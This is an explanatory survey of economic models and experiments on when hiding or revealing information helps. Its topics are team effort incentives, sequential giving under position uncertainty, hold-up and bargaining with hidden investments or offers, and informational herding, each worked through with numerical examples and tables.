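Suppose two workers have one task each, and the project succeeds only if both tasks do. Effort costs a worker $30. A task always succeeds if the worker makes an effort and succeeds half the time otherwise. Suppose effort is hidden and each worker expects the other to work. A worker promised a bonus of $v$ if the project succeeds then gets $v-30$ by working and $v/2$ on average by shirking. Each bonus must therefore be at least $60, and the manager pays $120 in total.

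If the second worker sees the first one's effort, the second still needs a $60 bonus. But if the first shirks, the second will too, because working would then earn the second $0.5\times 60-30=0$ and shirking would earn $0.25\times 60=15$. The first worker's shirking would therefore cut the chance of success to a quarter instead of a half. A $40 bonus is now enough to make the first worker work, since $40-30=40/4$, and the manager pays $100 in total. The manager's saving comes from the first worker, whose gain after the cost of effort falls from $30 to $10.

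Disclosure also makes the outcome more secure. With hidden effort and bonuses of $60, both workers may also shirk in equilibrium. To rule this out, the manager would have to offer one of them $120, enough to make working worthwhile even if the other shirks, which brings the total to $180. With visible effort and bonuses slightly above $40 and $60, both work in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

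Winter extended this to larger teams and proved that it doesn't matter whether a worker sees a colleague's effort directly or only through others. If workers act in a line and each sees only the previous one, shirking by the first still spreads to the last. The table shows the bonuses for three workers with the same costs and chances as before.

| What the workers see | First | Second | Third | Total |
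|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | $60 | $60 | $180 |
| Second and third see the first | $34.29 | $60 | $60 | $154.29 |
| Each sees the one before | $34.29 | $40 | $60 | $134.29 |

No arrangement is cheaper than the line. Bonuses rise along the line because later workers have fewer colleagues to influence, so they are less motivated by the fear of setting a bad example. *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006) works out the cheapest rewards for tasks done in sequence and considers how to order the workers and tasks.

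The manager saves money even when the second of two workers might not see what the first did. If the chance of seeing it is 50%, the first worker must be paid $48, so the manager saves $12 instead of the $20 saved when it is certain. Winter proved that the manager's cost falls steadily as this chance rises.

All this depends on the tasks being complements, so that one worker's effort is worth more when the others work too. Suppose instead that the project needs only one of two tasks to succeed, and that each task has an 80% chance of success with effort and 40% without. One worker's effort then adds 8 percentage points to the project's chance of success if the other works, but 24 if the other shirks. A second worker who sees the first shirk has more reason to work, so the first worker's shirking would not lead the second to shirk. Each needs a bonus of $375 whether or not the manager discloses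 effort. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010) likewise finds that transparency lowers the cost of incentives when tasks are complements, and that substitution between tasks hinders this.

A manager who can fit only a few people in each room should therefore seat workers with complementary tasks together. In Winter's example of a kitchen that makes turkey sandwiches, each room should have someone to cut the bread, someone to spread the mayonnaise and someone to slice the turkey, rather than three people cutting bread.

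Winter cites Teasley and colleagues (2002), who found that software teams in shared "war rooms" were twice as productive as similar teams in ordinary offices. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because people who share a room can also talk and help one another more easily.

### Hiding each person's place in the queue

Many fundraisers, unlike the team's manager, can't pay bonuses. A partial disclosure rule can sometimes get everyone to contribute without them, even when no one would contribute under full disclosure or full secrecy.

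*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) models $n$ people who take turns choosing whether to give one dollar or nothing. The organiser multiplies the total by $r$ and divides it equally among all $n$. Since $r$ is larger than 1 but smaller than $n$, everyone gains if all give, but each person gets back only $r/n$ of their own dollar. Each person sees how many of the previous $m$ people gave but isn't told their own place in the queue, and every order is equally likely.

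Suppose everyone gives unless they see that someone has not. A person who sees $m$ gifts knows that everyone so far has given. By giving too, they ensure that everyone after them gives, and they end up with $r-1$. If they refuse, nobody after them gives, and they get a share of the earlier gifts only. They could be in any position from $m+1$ to $n$, so they expect $(n+m-1)/2$ people to have given already. They therefore give if

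$$r-1\ \ge\ \frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{n+m-1}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\ \ge\ \frac{2n}{n-m+1}.$$

The first $m$ people see fewer than $m$ choices, so they can work out their positions. They give too, because they have even more to gain from setting a good example.

In a game with ten people and a return of $r=2.5$, each person sees only the previous person's choice. Someone who sees a gift expects five earlier gifts on average. Refusing would earn them $0.25\times 5=1.25$, while giving earns them 1.50, so everybody gives.

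If the organiser also tells people their places, cooperation breaks down, starting with the last person. The tenth person has nobody left to influence, so giving would cost a dollar and return 25 cents. The ninth knows that the tenth will refuse whatever happens, so the ninth refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone before them. Hiding the places prevents this, because the tenth person can't tell that they are last.

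Showing people more of the queue makes cooperation harder, because they learn that they are further along. With ten people, the return must be at least 2 for everyone to give if they see one earlier choice, 2.22 if they see two and 3.33 if they see five. If they see all nine earlier choices, it must be at least 10, which the model excludes because giving would then pay for itself. Nobody gives if people see no earlier choices, because no one can influence anyone else. Gallice and Monzón proved that if the return is too low for everyone to give, nobody gives in any equilibrium. They suggest that a charity whose return is too low could match part of each gift. For example, a sponsor who added 25 cents to every dollar would raise a return of 1.8 to 2.25, which is enough when people see two earlier choices.

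People must also be willing to refuse after seeing a refusal, or the threat that supports giving would not be credible. If each person sees at least two earlier choices, a single gift can't restore giving, because the next person will still see the refusal. If each sees only one, a gift would hide the refusal from everyone who comes later, so a person might be tempted to give. In this case, if the return is above $3-3/(n+1)$, people in equilibrium therefore give with some probability after seeing a refusal. This weakens each person's reason to give after a refusal, since later people might restore giving anyway.

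The rule doesn't guarantee cooperation. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, refusing is also an equilibrium. And when people see two or more earlier choices, a single mistaken refusal stops all later gifts.

This rule can still work if people receive hints about their places, but the required return rises gradually as the hints become more accurate. Suppose ten people each see two earlier choices and get a signal of their place, which is either correct or a random other place. The return must be at least 3.64 if the signal is correct half the time and 7.59 if it is correct 90% of the time.

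Gallice and Monzón also describe an earlier scheme by Nishihara (1997) for the many-player prisoner's dilemma. A planner keeps people's positions secret and sounds an alarm to everyone at once if anybody defects. In the giving game with ten people, such an alarm would work with a return as low as 1.82, because someone who hears no alarm might still be first in line. But the planner has to watch every move, whereas under Gallice and Monzón's rule people only need to see the person in front of them. Their rule also works in the prisoner's dilemma if the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator is small enough.

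### Sequential giving in the laboratory

Gächter and colleagues tested Varian's predictions with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 15 rounds in pairs, keeping the same role but changing partners at random each round. Each player had 17 tokens and could keep them for 50 points apiece or put them in a shared account that benefited both players. One player in each pair, the keener one, got a higher return from the account. The table gives the results for the pairs in which, in theory, the order of moves should matter.

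| | Gifts hidden | Less keen player first | Keener player first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Observed total | 14.3 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Keener player's predicted points | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,340 |
| Keener player's observed points | 1,289 | 1,293 | 1,203 |
| Other player's predicted points | 1,555 | 1,555 | 890 |
| Other player's observed points | 1,311 | 1,269 | 1,228 |

As predicted, the total was lowest when the keener player visibly went first, and it was statistically significantly lower than in each of the other two arrangements. But the drop was less than half as large as predicted, and the keener player gained nothing from going first. Both players gave exactly the predicted amounts in only 7% of the games in which the keener player led.

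Second movers often refused to make up for a leader who gave little, even though they lost points by refusing. When the less keen player led, the second mover punished the leader by giving less than the most profitable amount in 49% of games. About two-thirds of these punishments across the sequential games in the table came after the leader gave two tokens or fewer. Leaders therefore had a reason to give more than the theory predicts.

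In a second set of games, one player was so much keener on the project that theory predicts the same contributions in any order. Average total contributions hardly varied with the order, but both types of player earned more when they moved second. The keener player, for example, earned 1,321 points as second mover and 1,164 as first. The prediction of free riding was most accurate when the keener player moved first. A fairer split would then have required the second mover to reward a generous first mover, and players rewarded generosity less readily than they punished selfishness.

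Gächter and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in which the two players were almost equally keen. In theory, the order of moves should have changed the total by only one token. First movers tried to exploit their position in the early rounds, but by the end play was much the same in the sequential and simultaneous games. In a separate best-shot game, where players could not share the cost so easily, nearly everyone played as predicted.

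Showing gifts either lowered the total or made no significant difference in the first experiment, and lowered it slightly in the second. These results don't support Gallice and Monzón, who cite both experiments as signs that sequential giving may raise more money than simultaneous giving. The evidence for leading by example comes from other games, in which a selfish player would give nothing regardless of what the others did. Anwar and Georgalos report that first movers in those games tend to give more than later ones, and that later gifts rise with the first. A fundraiser should therefore find out whether seeing earlier gifts leads donors to give more or less.

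### Position uncertainty in the laboratory

Anwar and Georgalos tested Gallice and Monzón's rule with 96 subjects at Lancaster University. Subjects played ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. Each player had ten tokens and gave all or none of them to a project with a return of 3. Before learning what the others had done, players said what they would do after each possible report. The averages below are of these planned choices.

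| What players saw | Subjects | Prediction | Average gift, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous choice, place hidden | 32 | Everyone gives | 7.2 |
| Total of previous two choices, place hidden | 32 | Everyone gives | 6.8 |
| Total of previous two choices, place known | 32 | Nobody gives | 5.8 |

Hiding players' positions increased giving, and showing them one earlier choice led to at least as much giving as showing two. But telling players their positions reduced giving by much less than the theory predicts. After seeing two gifts, players gave 74% of the time when they knew their positions, compared with 82% when they didn't.

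When players didn't know their place in the sequence and saw that one of the last two people had refused, they still gave 78% of the time, although the equilibrium requires them to refuse. This forgiveness makes the rule less fragile than in theory, because one refusal doesn't end cooperation, but it also weakens the threat that is supposed to make people give.

When players saw only the previous choice and it was a refusal, they gave 54% of the time, close to the 53% the theory predicts. This doesn't show that individuals were randomising as the theory says, because the mix of player types that Anwar and Georgalos estimated would also produce gifts about 54% of the time. In their estimate, about 41% of the players in this treatment always gave, 26% followed the theory, and most of the rest gave only if the previous person had.

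Across the three treatments, 18% to 26% of players fitted Gallice and Monzón's model. When positions were hidden, most of the others were altruists, who always gave, or conditional cooperators, who gave if they saw at least one gift. When players knew their positions, the estimated share of altruists fell to about 7% and the share of conditional cooperators rose to 67%. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that some players who always gave may have been trying to encourage later players, which makes less sense if everyone expects the last player to refuse.

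People were less generous when the game was a prisoner's dilemma. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), players also didn't know their places and saw only part of the earlier play. About 30% behaved as the theory predicts, but most were free riders. An organiser who hides people's places in the queue therefore can't count on as much giving as in the Lancaster experiment, where many people would have given anyway.

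## Bargaining: hiding investments and rejected offers

A negotiator who has seen the other side's earlier moves can use them to get better terms. A supplier who sees that a customer has bought machinery that uses its parts can charge more for them, and the prospect of this can stop the customer from investing. A house buyer who learns which offers the owner has refused can draw conclusions about the house, and this can prevent a sale.

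### A seller who sees the investment

A factory owner needs a part that only one supplier makes. The part is worth $100,000 to him, or $200,000 if he first spends $50,000 on new machinery. The supplier can make the part at no cost. She names a price, and he accepts or refuses. If he invests and they trade, their combined gain is $150,000. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

If she sees whether he has invested, she charges exactly what the part is worth to him. He would pay 50 for the machinery and get nothing back, so he doesn't invest, and she charges 100 and takes the whole gain. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract that rewarded the investment could avoid it, but the type and quality of an investment are often too hard to verify. His decision not to invest is a commitment effect, because he makes it knowing that she will see his choice.

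Suppose the designer hides the buyer's investment from the seller. If the buyer were certain to invest, the seller would charge 200 and he would lose 50. If he were certain not to, she would charge 100, and he could gain 50 by secretly investing. In equilibrium he therefore has to randomise. He invests half the time, which makes her indifferent between selling for 100 every time and selling for 200 half the time. She charges each price half the time, which makes him indifferent between investing and not.

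Hiding the investment gains them nothing here. His investments add 25 on average after costs. But a quarter of the time, she asks for 200 when he hasn't invested, and they lose a trade worth 100, for an average loss of 25. He gets 0 and she gets 100, as before. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) uses this example in smaller units and attributes the general result to Gul. With a single offer and a cost proportional to the probability of investing, hiding the investment changes neither side's payoff.

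Krähmer showed that the buyer does gain if the cost rises faster than that. Suppose he chooses the probability $f$ that his project succeeds, at a cost of $50f+50f^2$. If the seller charges 100, he chooses $f=1/2$, because raising $f$ further would cost him more than he would gain. She is then willing to charge 100, since a price of 200 would sell only half the time. His investment is efficient, and he keeps 12.5. Higher costs help him because she can then be sure that he won't secretly invest too much.

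### Why frequent offers restore investment

In *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul, 2001), the seller can make a new offer after each refusal. If the time between offers is short, the buyer invests efficiently even though the seller makes all the offers and takes all the gains.

The argument builds on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. After a buyer rejects an offer, the seller wants to lower the price and can't promise not to, so buyers who expect a lower price wait for it. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) summarises the standard result. If even the least keen buyer values the good at more than zero, very frequent offers lead to almost immediate trade, and the seller earns little more than that buyer's valuation.

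This result would imply a price near 100 in the factory example if the share of keen buyers were fixed, but here the buyer decides whether to become one. If the price fell to 100 almost at once, he would always invest, and the seller would then have no reason to lower it. The more confident she is that he has invested, the more refusals it takes to change her mind, and the longer her price stays high. In equilibrium, he invests just often enough to keep the price at a level where investing barely pays.

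If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, the buyer invests 99.9% of the time. The seller's first price is about 150, and a buyer who has invested usually accepts it. If he keeps refusing, the price falls to 100 after six or seven rounds. She earns 144 on average, close to the maximum of 150, and he earns nothing. If each round reduces the value by 40% instead, he invests 81% of the time and she earns 125. In both cases she earns more than the 100 she would get if she could see his investment.

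This solution depends on the seller readily lowering her price. If she wants a reputation for holding firm, the buyer can expect to gain less by waiting, and he may invest too little even though she can't see his investment.

### Letting the seller see part of the time

*Information and bargaining in the hold-up problem* (Lau, 2008) describes a trade-off between encouraging investment, which requires some secrecy, and avoiding failed negotiations, which requires some information. An intermediate level of information can be best when the seller makes only one offer, but full secrecy is best with repeated bargaining.

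Suppose the supplier sees whether he has invested with probability $r$ and otherwise sees nothing. If $r$ is below 1/2, he still invests half the time, and the total gain is

$$100+50r .$$

The gain rises with $r$ because the seller loses fewer trades. When she sees that the buyer hasn't invested, she charges 100 and he buys. When she sees nothing, she charges 200 less often as $r$ rises, because he needs more low prices in those cases to make investing worthwhile. As $r$ approaches 1/2, she almost always charges 100 when she sees nothing, and the total approaches 125. Above 1/2, she captures the return on his investment too often, so he stops investing and the total falls back to 100. A designer who isn't sure of the exact numbers should therefore err toward too little observation.

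In *Information control in the hold-up problem*, Nguyen and Tan (2019) found a way around Lau's trade-off. The buyer invests because the seller sometimes fails to notice an investment and undercharges him, but trades fail when she doesn't notice that he hasn't invested and overcharges him. The designer can prevent this overcharging while still letting the seller miss some investments.

In the example, the designer could arrange an inspection that misses half of all investments but never reports one that didn't happen. If the inspection finds machinery, the seller charges 200. If it finds none, she charges 100 as long as the buyer is no more likely to have invested than not. He can therefore invest two-thirds of the time, since he is then equally likely to have invested or not when the inspection finds nothing. No trade fails, and the total gain is 133. Nguyen and Tan point out that companies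 can often specify the frequency and areas of inspections in a contract even when they can't specify the investment itself.

### Showing the odds but hiding the result

The supplier gets all the gains in these one-offer schemes. The factory owner can keep some of them if he can show her which project he chose but not its result. Suppose he publicly chooses a project with slightly less than a 50% chance of success, at a cost of 50 times that chance, and only he learns the result. She charges 100, because at 200 she would sell less than half the time. He gains about 25 on average. If his choice were secret, he would be tempted to pick a project with better odds, and she would no longer charge only 100.

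In *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing*, Condorelli and Szentes (2016) let the buyer choose any probability distribution for his value between 0 and 1, at no cost. If the seller sees the distribution but not the value, the buyer chooses one in which his value is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$, for every $p$ from $1/e$ to 1. Every price in that range earns her $1/e$ on average, or about 0.37, so she is willing to charge the lowest one. At that price, he also gets $1/e$ on average. If she can't see the distribution, she charges 1 and he gets nothing.

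The table compares the arrangements in the factory example. In the repeated case, each round of delay costs 10%.

| What the supplier learns | Chance he invests | His gain | Her gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether he invested | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing, one offer | 50% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Whether he invested, just under half the time | 50% | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| Result of an inspection that misses half of investments | 67% | 0 | 133 | 133 |
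| Nothing, repeated offers | 99.9% | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| The odds of success but not the result | 50% | 25 | 100 | 125 |

A designer who wants the largest total gain should hide the investment and let the supplier make offers quickly. A designer acting for factory owners should publish their plans but keep the results confidential. *Information and the Hold-Up Problem*, by Hermalin and Katz, also found that the buyer can benefit when the seller can observe an investment. It shows that observation harms the seller and reduces both investment and the total gain under some conditions, but raises investment and welfare under others.

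### How refusing an offer can block a sale

A refusal is also a move that later players may see. In *Public vs. Private Offers in the Market for Lemons*, Hörner and Vieille (2009) studied an owner who knows the quality of what she is selling and receives one offer from each buyer in turn until she accepts one. Bargaining is likely to reach an impasse if later buyers can see the offers she refused, but if they can't, she always sells eventually, though only after a delay.

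Suppose a house is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound house is worth 500 to any buyer and 400 to its owner, and a faulty one is worth 250 to a buyer and 200 to its owner. A sale would create a gain in either case, but the owner of a sound house would accept only an offer of at least 400, and the house is worth only 375 to a buyer on average. A buyer who offered 400 would break even if the chance that the house is sound were 60%. Each round of waiting reduces the owner's gain from a sale by 10%.

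Hörner and Vieille solved this two-quality case exactly. With public offers, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. If buyers think the chance that the house is sound is above 60%, the next one offers 400, and the owner accepts.
2. Suppose refusing a lower offer would push the chance above 60%. The owner of a faulty house would then refuse it and wait for 400, unless the offer was at least 380. No buyer would pay that much, because only the owner of a faulty house would accept.
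3. Refusals can therefore raise the chance to 60% but no further. At exactly 60%, a buyer gains nothing by offering 400, and in equilibrium he doesn't. A lower offer fails for the reason in step 2. No buyer makes an offer that the owner would accept.
4. The first buyer knows that this impasse is coming, and so does the owner. He therefore needs to offer only 200. The owner of a faulty house accepts one time in three, which is just often enough to make a refusal raise the chance to 60%.

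The house sells to the first buyer one time in six and otherwise never sells. The first buyer gains 8.3 on average and the owner gains nothing. The impasse arises because the owner can't promise not to look for another offer. If she could, a later buyer could offer slightly more than 200, and the owner of a faulty house would accept.

With private offers, later buyers know how many offers the seller has refused but not how high they were. The impasse can't be an equilibrium, because a buyer could break it by offering 210. The owner of a faulty house would accept if she expected no better offer. Refusing 210 wouldn't make later buyers think better of the house, because they wouldn't know how much she had turned down.

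In the equilibrium with private offers, the first buyer offers 250, and the owner of a faulty house again accepts one time in three. Each later buyer offers 400 with a probability of 3.7% and 250 otherwise. The owner refuses 250 and accepts 400, so an owner who doesn't sell to the first buyer meets 27 more on average before she sells. The buyers break even. The average gain from trade, after allowing for delay, is 25, and all of it goes to owners of faulty houses. That is three times the gain with public offers, but the gain would be 75 if every house sold immediately.

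### What the result says about efficiency

Hörner and Vieille proved that when the good has only two possible qualities, the total gain is larger with private offers if the owner is patient enough and the good is worth less to buyers on average than the owner of a high-quality one would accept. Both conditions hold in the house example. Hörner and Vieille did not prove that the gain is larger in the general model, in which quality can lie anywhere in a range. There they proved that with public offers only the first buyer has any chance of success, and that with private offers a sale always happens eventually. But a late enough sale can be worth less than a chance of an early one.

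In a 2006 draft, Hörner and Vieille reported that they had found no example in which public offers were more efficient overall than private ones. They also showed that delay still causes losses even when each wait between offers causes almost none, and that neither public nor private offers reach the best outcome that a bargaining procedure could achieve. In one of their examples, owners of the lowest-quality goods prefer public offers, and the first buyer can too.

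According to the draft, showing each buyer only the last refused offer is enough to cause the impasse. Letting the owner send messages about quality or price doesn't help, because owners of every quality would send whichever message brought the best offer. If offers have to be public, as with many takeover bids, the owner does better when buyers compete at the same time than when they make offers one by one.

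An owner who can choose whether to reveal each offer may not be able to keep them secret. If buyers assume that an unrevealed offer was very low, she has to reveal it, and the outcome is the same as when offers are public. If they instead take a revealed offer as a sign that the quality was barely high enough for her to refuse it, she doesn't reveal it. Both outcomes are equilibria. A platform that wants private offers would do better to forbid disclosure than to rely on agents' habit of keeping offers secret, even though a broker quoted in the draft thought that "only a bad agent would reveal them".

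### Transparency in other markets

Private offers keep their advantage when buyers compete. *Transparency and Distressed Sales under Asymmetric Information*, by Fuchs, Öry and Skrzypacz, studies an informed owner who urgently needs cash and faces several competing buyers at each date. With two chances to trade, every equilibrium with private offers has more trade than any equilibrium with public ones. Under some further conditions, private offers make nobody worse off. If missing a final deadline is costly, trade can stop before the deadline only when offers are public.

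Kaya and Liu (2015), in *Transparency and price formation*, studied a buyer who privately knows how much he values a good and sellers who take turns naming a price. They found that hiding past prices leads to lower prices and faster trade.

Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Two sellers with no costs each name one price, and waiting for the second seller reduces the buyer's gain by a fifth.

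| | First price public | First price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First price | $30 | $15 |
| Second price | $25 | $12.50 |
| Chance of a sale to the first seller | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of any sale | 75% | 87.5% |

If the second seller can see that the first one charged more than usual, she realises that a buyer who refused that price may still value the good highly, and she charges more too. The buyer expects this, so he is more willing to accept the first seller's high price. If the first price is hidden, the second seller can't respond to an increase, and the first seller loses more customers by raising the price.

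Hiding offers helps the informed side in both models, but in Kaya and Liu's market the informed side is the buyer. A consumer agency that wants lower prices there should therefore hide past offers, while a sellers' association would want to publish them.

Privacy has less predictable effects when other buyers can interrupt a negotiation. *Privacy in Bargaining* (Chaves, 2020) models a seller negotiating with one buyer while potential rivals can start a bidding war. The rivals see the seller's offers if bargaining is public, but only how long the talks have lasted if it is private. Privacy typically helps the seller, raises prices and lengthens the delay if rivals prefer to bid against a buyer with a low value. All three effects reverse if they prefer to bid against one with a high value.

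### Keeping one contract private from the next

A buyer often deals with one seller and then another, and the first seller may be able to tell the second what the buyer bought. Calzolari and Pavan (2006), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, found that the first seller should keep everything private if three conditions hold: she has no stake in the second deal, buyers who value her product highly also tend to value the second one highly, and what a buyer gets from her doesn't change what the second product is worth to him.

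Suppose 60% of buyers value each of two products at $200 and the rest value each at $100. Neither seller has costs. With privacy, each seller charges $200, sells only to the keen buyers and earns $120 per buyer on average. If the second seller learns who bought the first product, she will charge $100 to anyone who refused to pay $200 for it. Keen buyers would then refuse the first product to get the second for $100. The first seller's best response is to charge everyone $100, so disclosure lowers her earnings from $120 to $100 per buyer. Disclosure saves keen buyers $100 on the first product. Calzolari and Pavan likewise found that disclosure doesn't necessarily hurt the buyer.

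When any of the three conditions fails, the first seller may prefer disclosure even if the second pays nothing for the information. Suppose the 60% of buyers who value the first product at $200 value the second at $100, and the other 40% have the opposite values. With privacy, the second seller charges $100 and the first again earns $120. With disclosure, the second seller charges $100 to people who bought the first product but $200 to people who refused it, because she takes a refusal as a sign that they value her product at $200. The first seller can then charge everyone almost $200. Buyers who value the first product at only $100 still pay, because buying it saves them $100 on the second.

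## Learning from predecessors: hiding early choices to prevent herding

People often watch earlier choices only to learn from them. Someone who sees a full restaurant, for example, may infer that the people inside know something about the food. Diners don't affect one another's meals, whereas each grower's crates lowered the price the other received. Early diners gain nothing by influencing later ones, so there is no commitment effect. Hiding early choices can still help, because people who copy others don't reveal what they know themselves.

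### How a herd forms

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who arrive one at a time and choose between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A goes first.

That person chooses A. The second person's signal favours B, but it cancels out the first person's, so the second person also chooses A because of the 51%. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A with either signal, so they learn nothing from that choice. They choose A too, as does everyone else. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a herd externality.

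Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, studied the same problem independently. In an informational cascade, a person's choice doesn't depend on their own signal, so later people learn nothing new from it. The next person is then in the same position, and the cascade continues even if the choice is wrong.

Suppose two options are equally likely to be the better one, and each person's signal is right 70% of the time. People who are indifferent follow their own signal, as in Banerjee's model and in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025). The first two people therefore follow their own signals. If they agree, they are right with probability $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or 84.5%. A third person with a contrary signal still thinks the first two are 70% likely to be right, and copies them. If the first two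 disagree, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. A herd therefore starts as soon as one option leads by two choices, a rule that *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) also derives.

Each pair of signals is right twice with probability 0.49, wrong twice with probability 0.09, and split otherwise. A split pair changes nothing, so the herd is wrong with probability

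$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09}=\frac{0.09}{0.58}\approx 15.5\%.$$

On average, only 3.4 people use their own signals before the herd starts. If indifferent people toss a coin instead, others can infer less about a person's signal from their choice, and the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues gives a 24.7% probability of a wrong herd.

Herds form because people's choices reveal only part of what they know. If everyone could also see earlier signals, contrary signals would accumulate and eventually overturn a wrong majority. In this example, people would make only about 2.6 mistakes in total on average, however many took part. Banerjee adds that there is no herding when people can fine-tune their choices enough to reveal exactly what they know, as when each person names their best estimate of a number. A designer should therefore consider publishing people's reasons before deciding to hide their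 choices.

### How many people should choose blind

Banerjee showed that society can do better if the first few people can't see one another's choices. In a large enough population, a designer who picks the right size for this group can make the share of wrong choices as small as desired. Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggested delaying publication of the first choices.

In the example with 70% signals, suppose the designer publishes the first eleven choices only after all eleven people have chosen. The majority is wrong if at least six of them have wrong signals, which happens 7.8% of the time. The twelfth person errs just as often. But a lead of 6 to 5 is too small to make the next person ignore a contrary signal, so people keep using their own signals, and the eventual herd is wrong only 5.1% of the time.

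Hiding early choices raises the expected number of mistakes among the first eleven people from 2.2 to 3.3. Each of them errs 30% of the time, whereas if every choice were visible, the error rate would fall from 30% for the first two people to 15.7% for the eleventh. But later people eventually err about 10 percentage points less often, so hiding reduces the total number of mistakes if there are at least 23 people.

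To find the best number of people to choose blind, let $N$ be the size of the population, $k$ the number who choose blind, and $w_k$ the probability that the eventual herd is wrong. The expected number of mistakes is approximately

$$0.3k+w_k(N-k),$$

plus a small amount for people who choose after the blind phase but before a herd has formed. Raising $k$ from 11 to 13 adds about half a mistake among the two extra people, but lowers everyone else's error rate by about one percentage point. This is worthwhile if there are more than 62 people in total. The table includes the small extra term.

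| Population | Best number to choose blind | Expected mistakes, all choices visible | Expected mistakes, best number blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 11 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 15 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 155.7 | 14.6 |

The best number of people to hide earlier choices from grows much more slowly than the population, because each extra pair of them improves the herd's decisions by less than the pair before.

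Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls such people guinea pigs and analyses how a social planner, or a firm whose product is either good or worthless, would use the power to make some people decide early. This offers an explanation for promotions, which a firm can use to overcome the herd externality and increase its sales. In the example above, having eleven people choose blind raises a good product's chance of winning the herd from 84.5% to 94.9%. The seller of a worthless product would rather have every choice visible, since blind choices cut its chance of winning the herd from 15.5% to 5.1%.

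People who know their place in the queue will disagree about whether to hide early choices. The third person errs 21.6% of the time when earlier choices are visible and 30% when they are hidden, so they would want to look. Banerjee argues that people might all agree to hide the first choices if they were asked before learning the order. A designer who announces the rule after people know their places must enforce it.

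The order of choices also matters when some people are better informed. Suppose the first person's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Everyone else then copies the first person, and the herd is wrong 25% of the time instead of 15.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for the best-informed people to choose last, when they can also break a mistaken herd. If an expert has to go first, hiding the expert's choice for a while would have a similar benefit.

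The independent choices can be spread over time instead of all coming at the start. In *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017), the best long-run policy is for the person at time $t$ to follow their own signal with probability $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. The probability of a mistake then falls in proportion to $1/t$. A website could try to approximate this by hiding past choices from a random share of visitors and reducing that share over time.

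### Waiting for a clear lead

A designer can also decide when to publish by looking at the choices themselves. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) asked what rule people should follow to maximise the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. They found that herds should still form, but less readily than when each person cares only about their own payoff. In an earlier version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, Smith and Sørensen (2005) found that people should lean towards less popular actions. Once earlier choices clearly favour one action, successors learn little from another person who follows the crowd.

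In the example with 70% signals, people should keep using their own signals even after one option leads by two. A disclosure rule can make them do so. The designer says nothing until one option leads by, say, five choices, and then announces which option it is. Silence is equally likely whichever option is better, so it tells people nothing, and they follow their own signals. After the announcement, everyone copies the leading option. If the announcement comes at a lead of $L$, the herd is wrong with probability

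$$\frac{0.3^L}{0.3^L+0.7^L}.$$

| Lead that triggers the announcement | Average number who use their own signals | Chance that the herd is wrong | Expected mistakes among 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 15.5% | 16.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.3% | 8.8 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 3.3% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 1.4% | 4.9 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 0.6% | 5.0 |

A lead of two gives the same result as showing every choice. With a lead of five, 100 people make 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 7.4 when the first fifteen choose without seeing earlier choices. The rule does better than hiding a fixed number of choices because it stops early when the choices are lopsided and waits longer when they are close. It works through disclosure alone because the two options are equally likely to be better and the signals are equally accurate for both. In general, the planner may need to pay people to follow the best rule. Smith and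 colleagues found payments that would work, and these depend partly on what the next person does.

Limiting whose choices people see can have a similar effect. In *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016), people see only the earlier choices that a random network links them to. The expected number of wrong choices is far lower with an intermediate number of links than when people see everyone or no one. With too few links, people rely too much on their own signals, and with too many, they herd too soon.

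If a herd has already formed, the designer can publish new facts about the options. A herd that has copied the same few people for years has no more evidence behind it than it had at the start, so a little contrary evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public signals on 1,000 people who receive signals that are right 75% of the time and toss a coin when indifferent. The chance of ending in the correct herd rises from 81% to 86% if one public signal arrives on average, and to 98% if ten do. But publishing weak evidence before the first choice can leave some people worse off, because it makes early choices less informative. A health agency with sketchy early findings therefore has a harder decision about whether to publish than one that wants to correct an established habit.

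### Why disclosure can't eliminate the problem

In the 70% example, no disclosure rule can keep the expected number of mistakes finite if the queue is endless. A person's choice teaches others something only if it depends on that person's signal, and people who follow their signals err 30% of the time. If only finitely many people follow their signals, the herd that forms afterwards may be wrong forever, and if infinitely many do, they make infinitely many mistakes.

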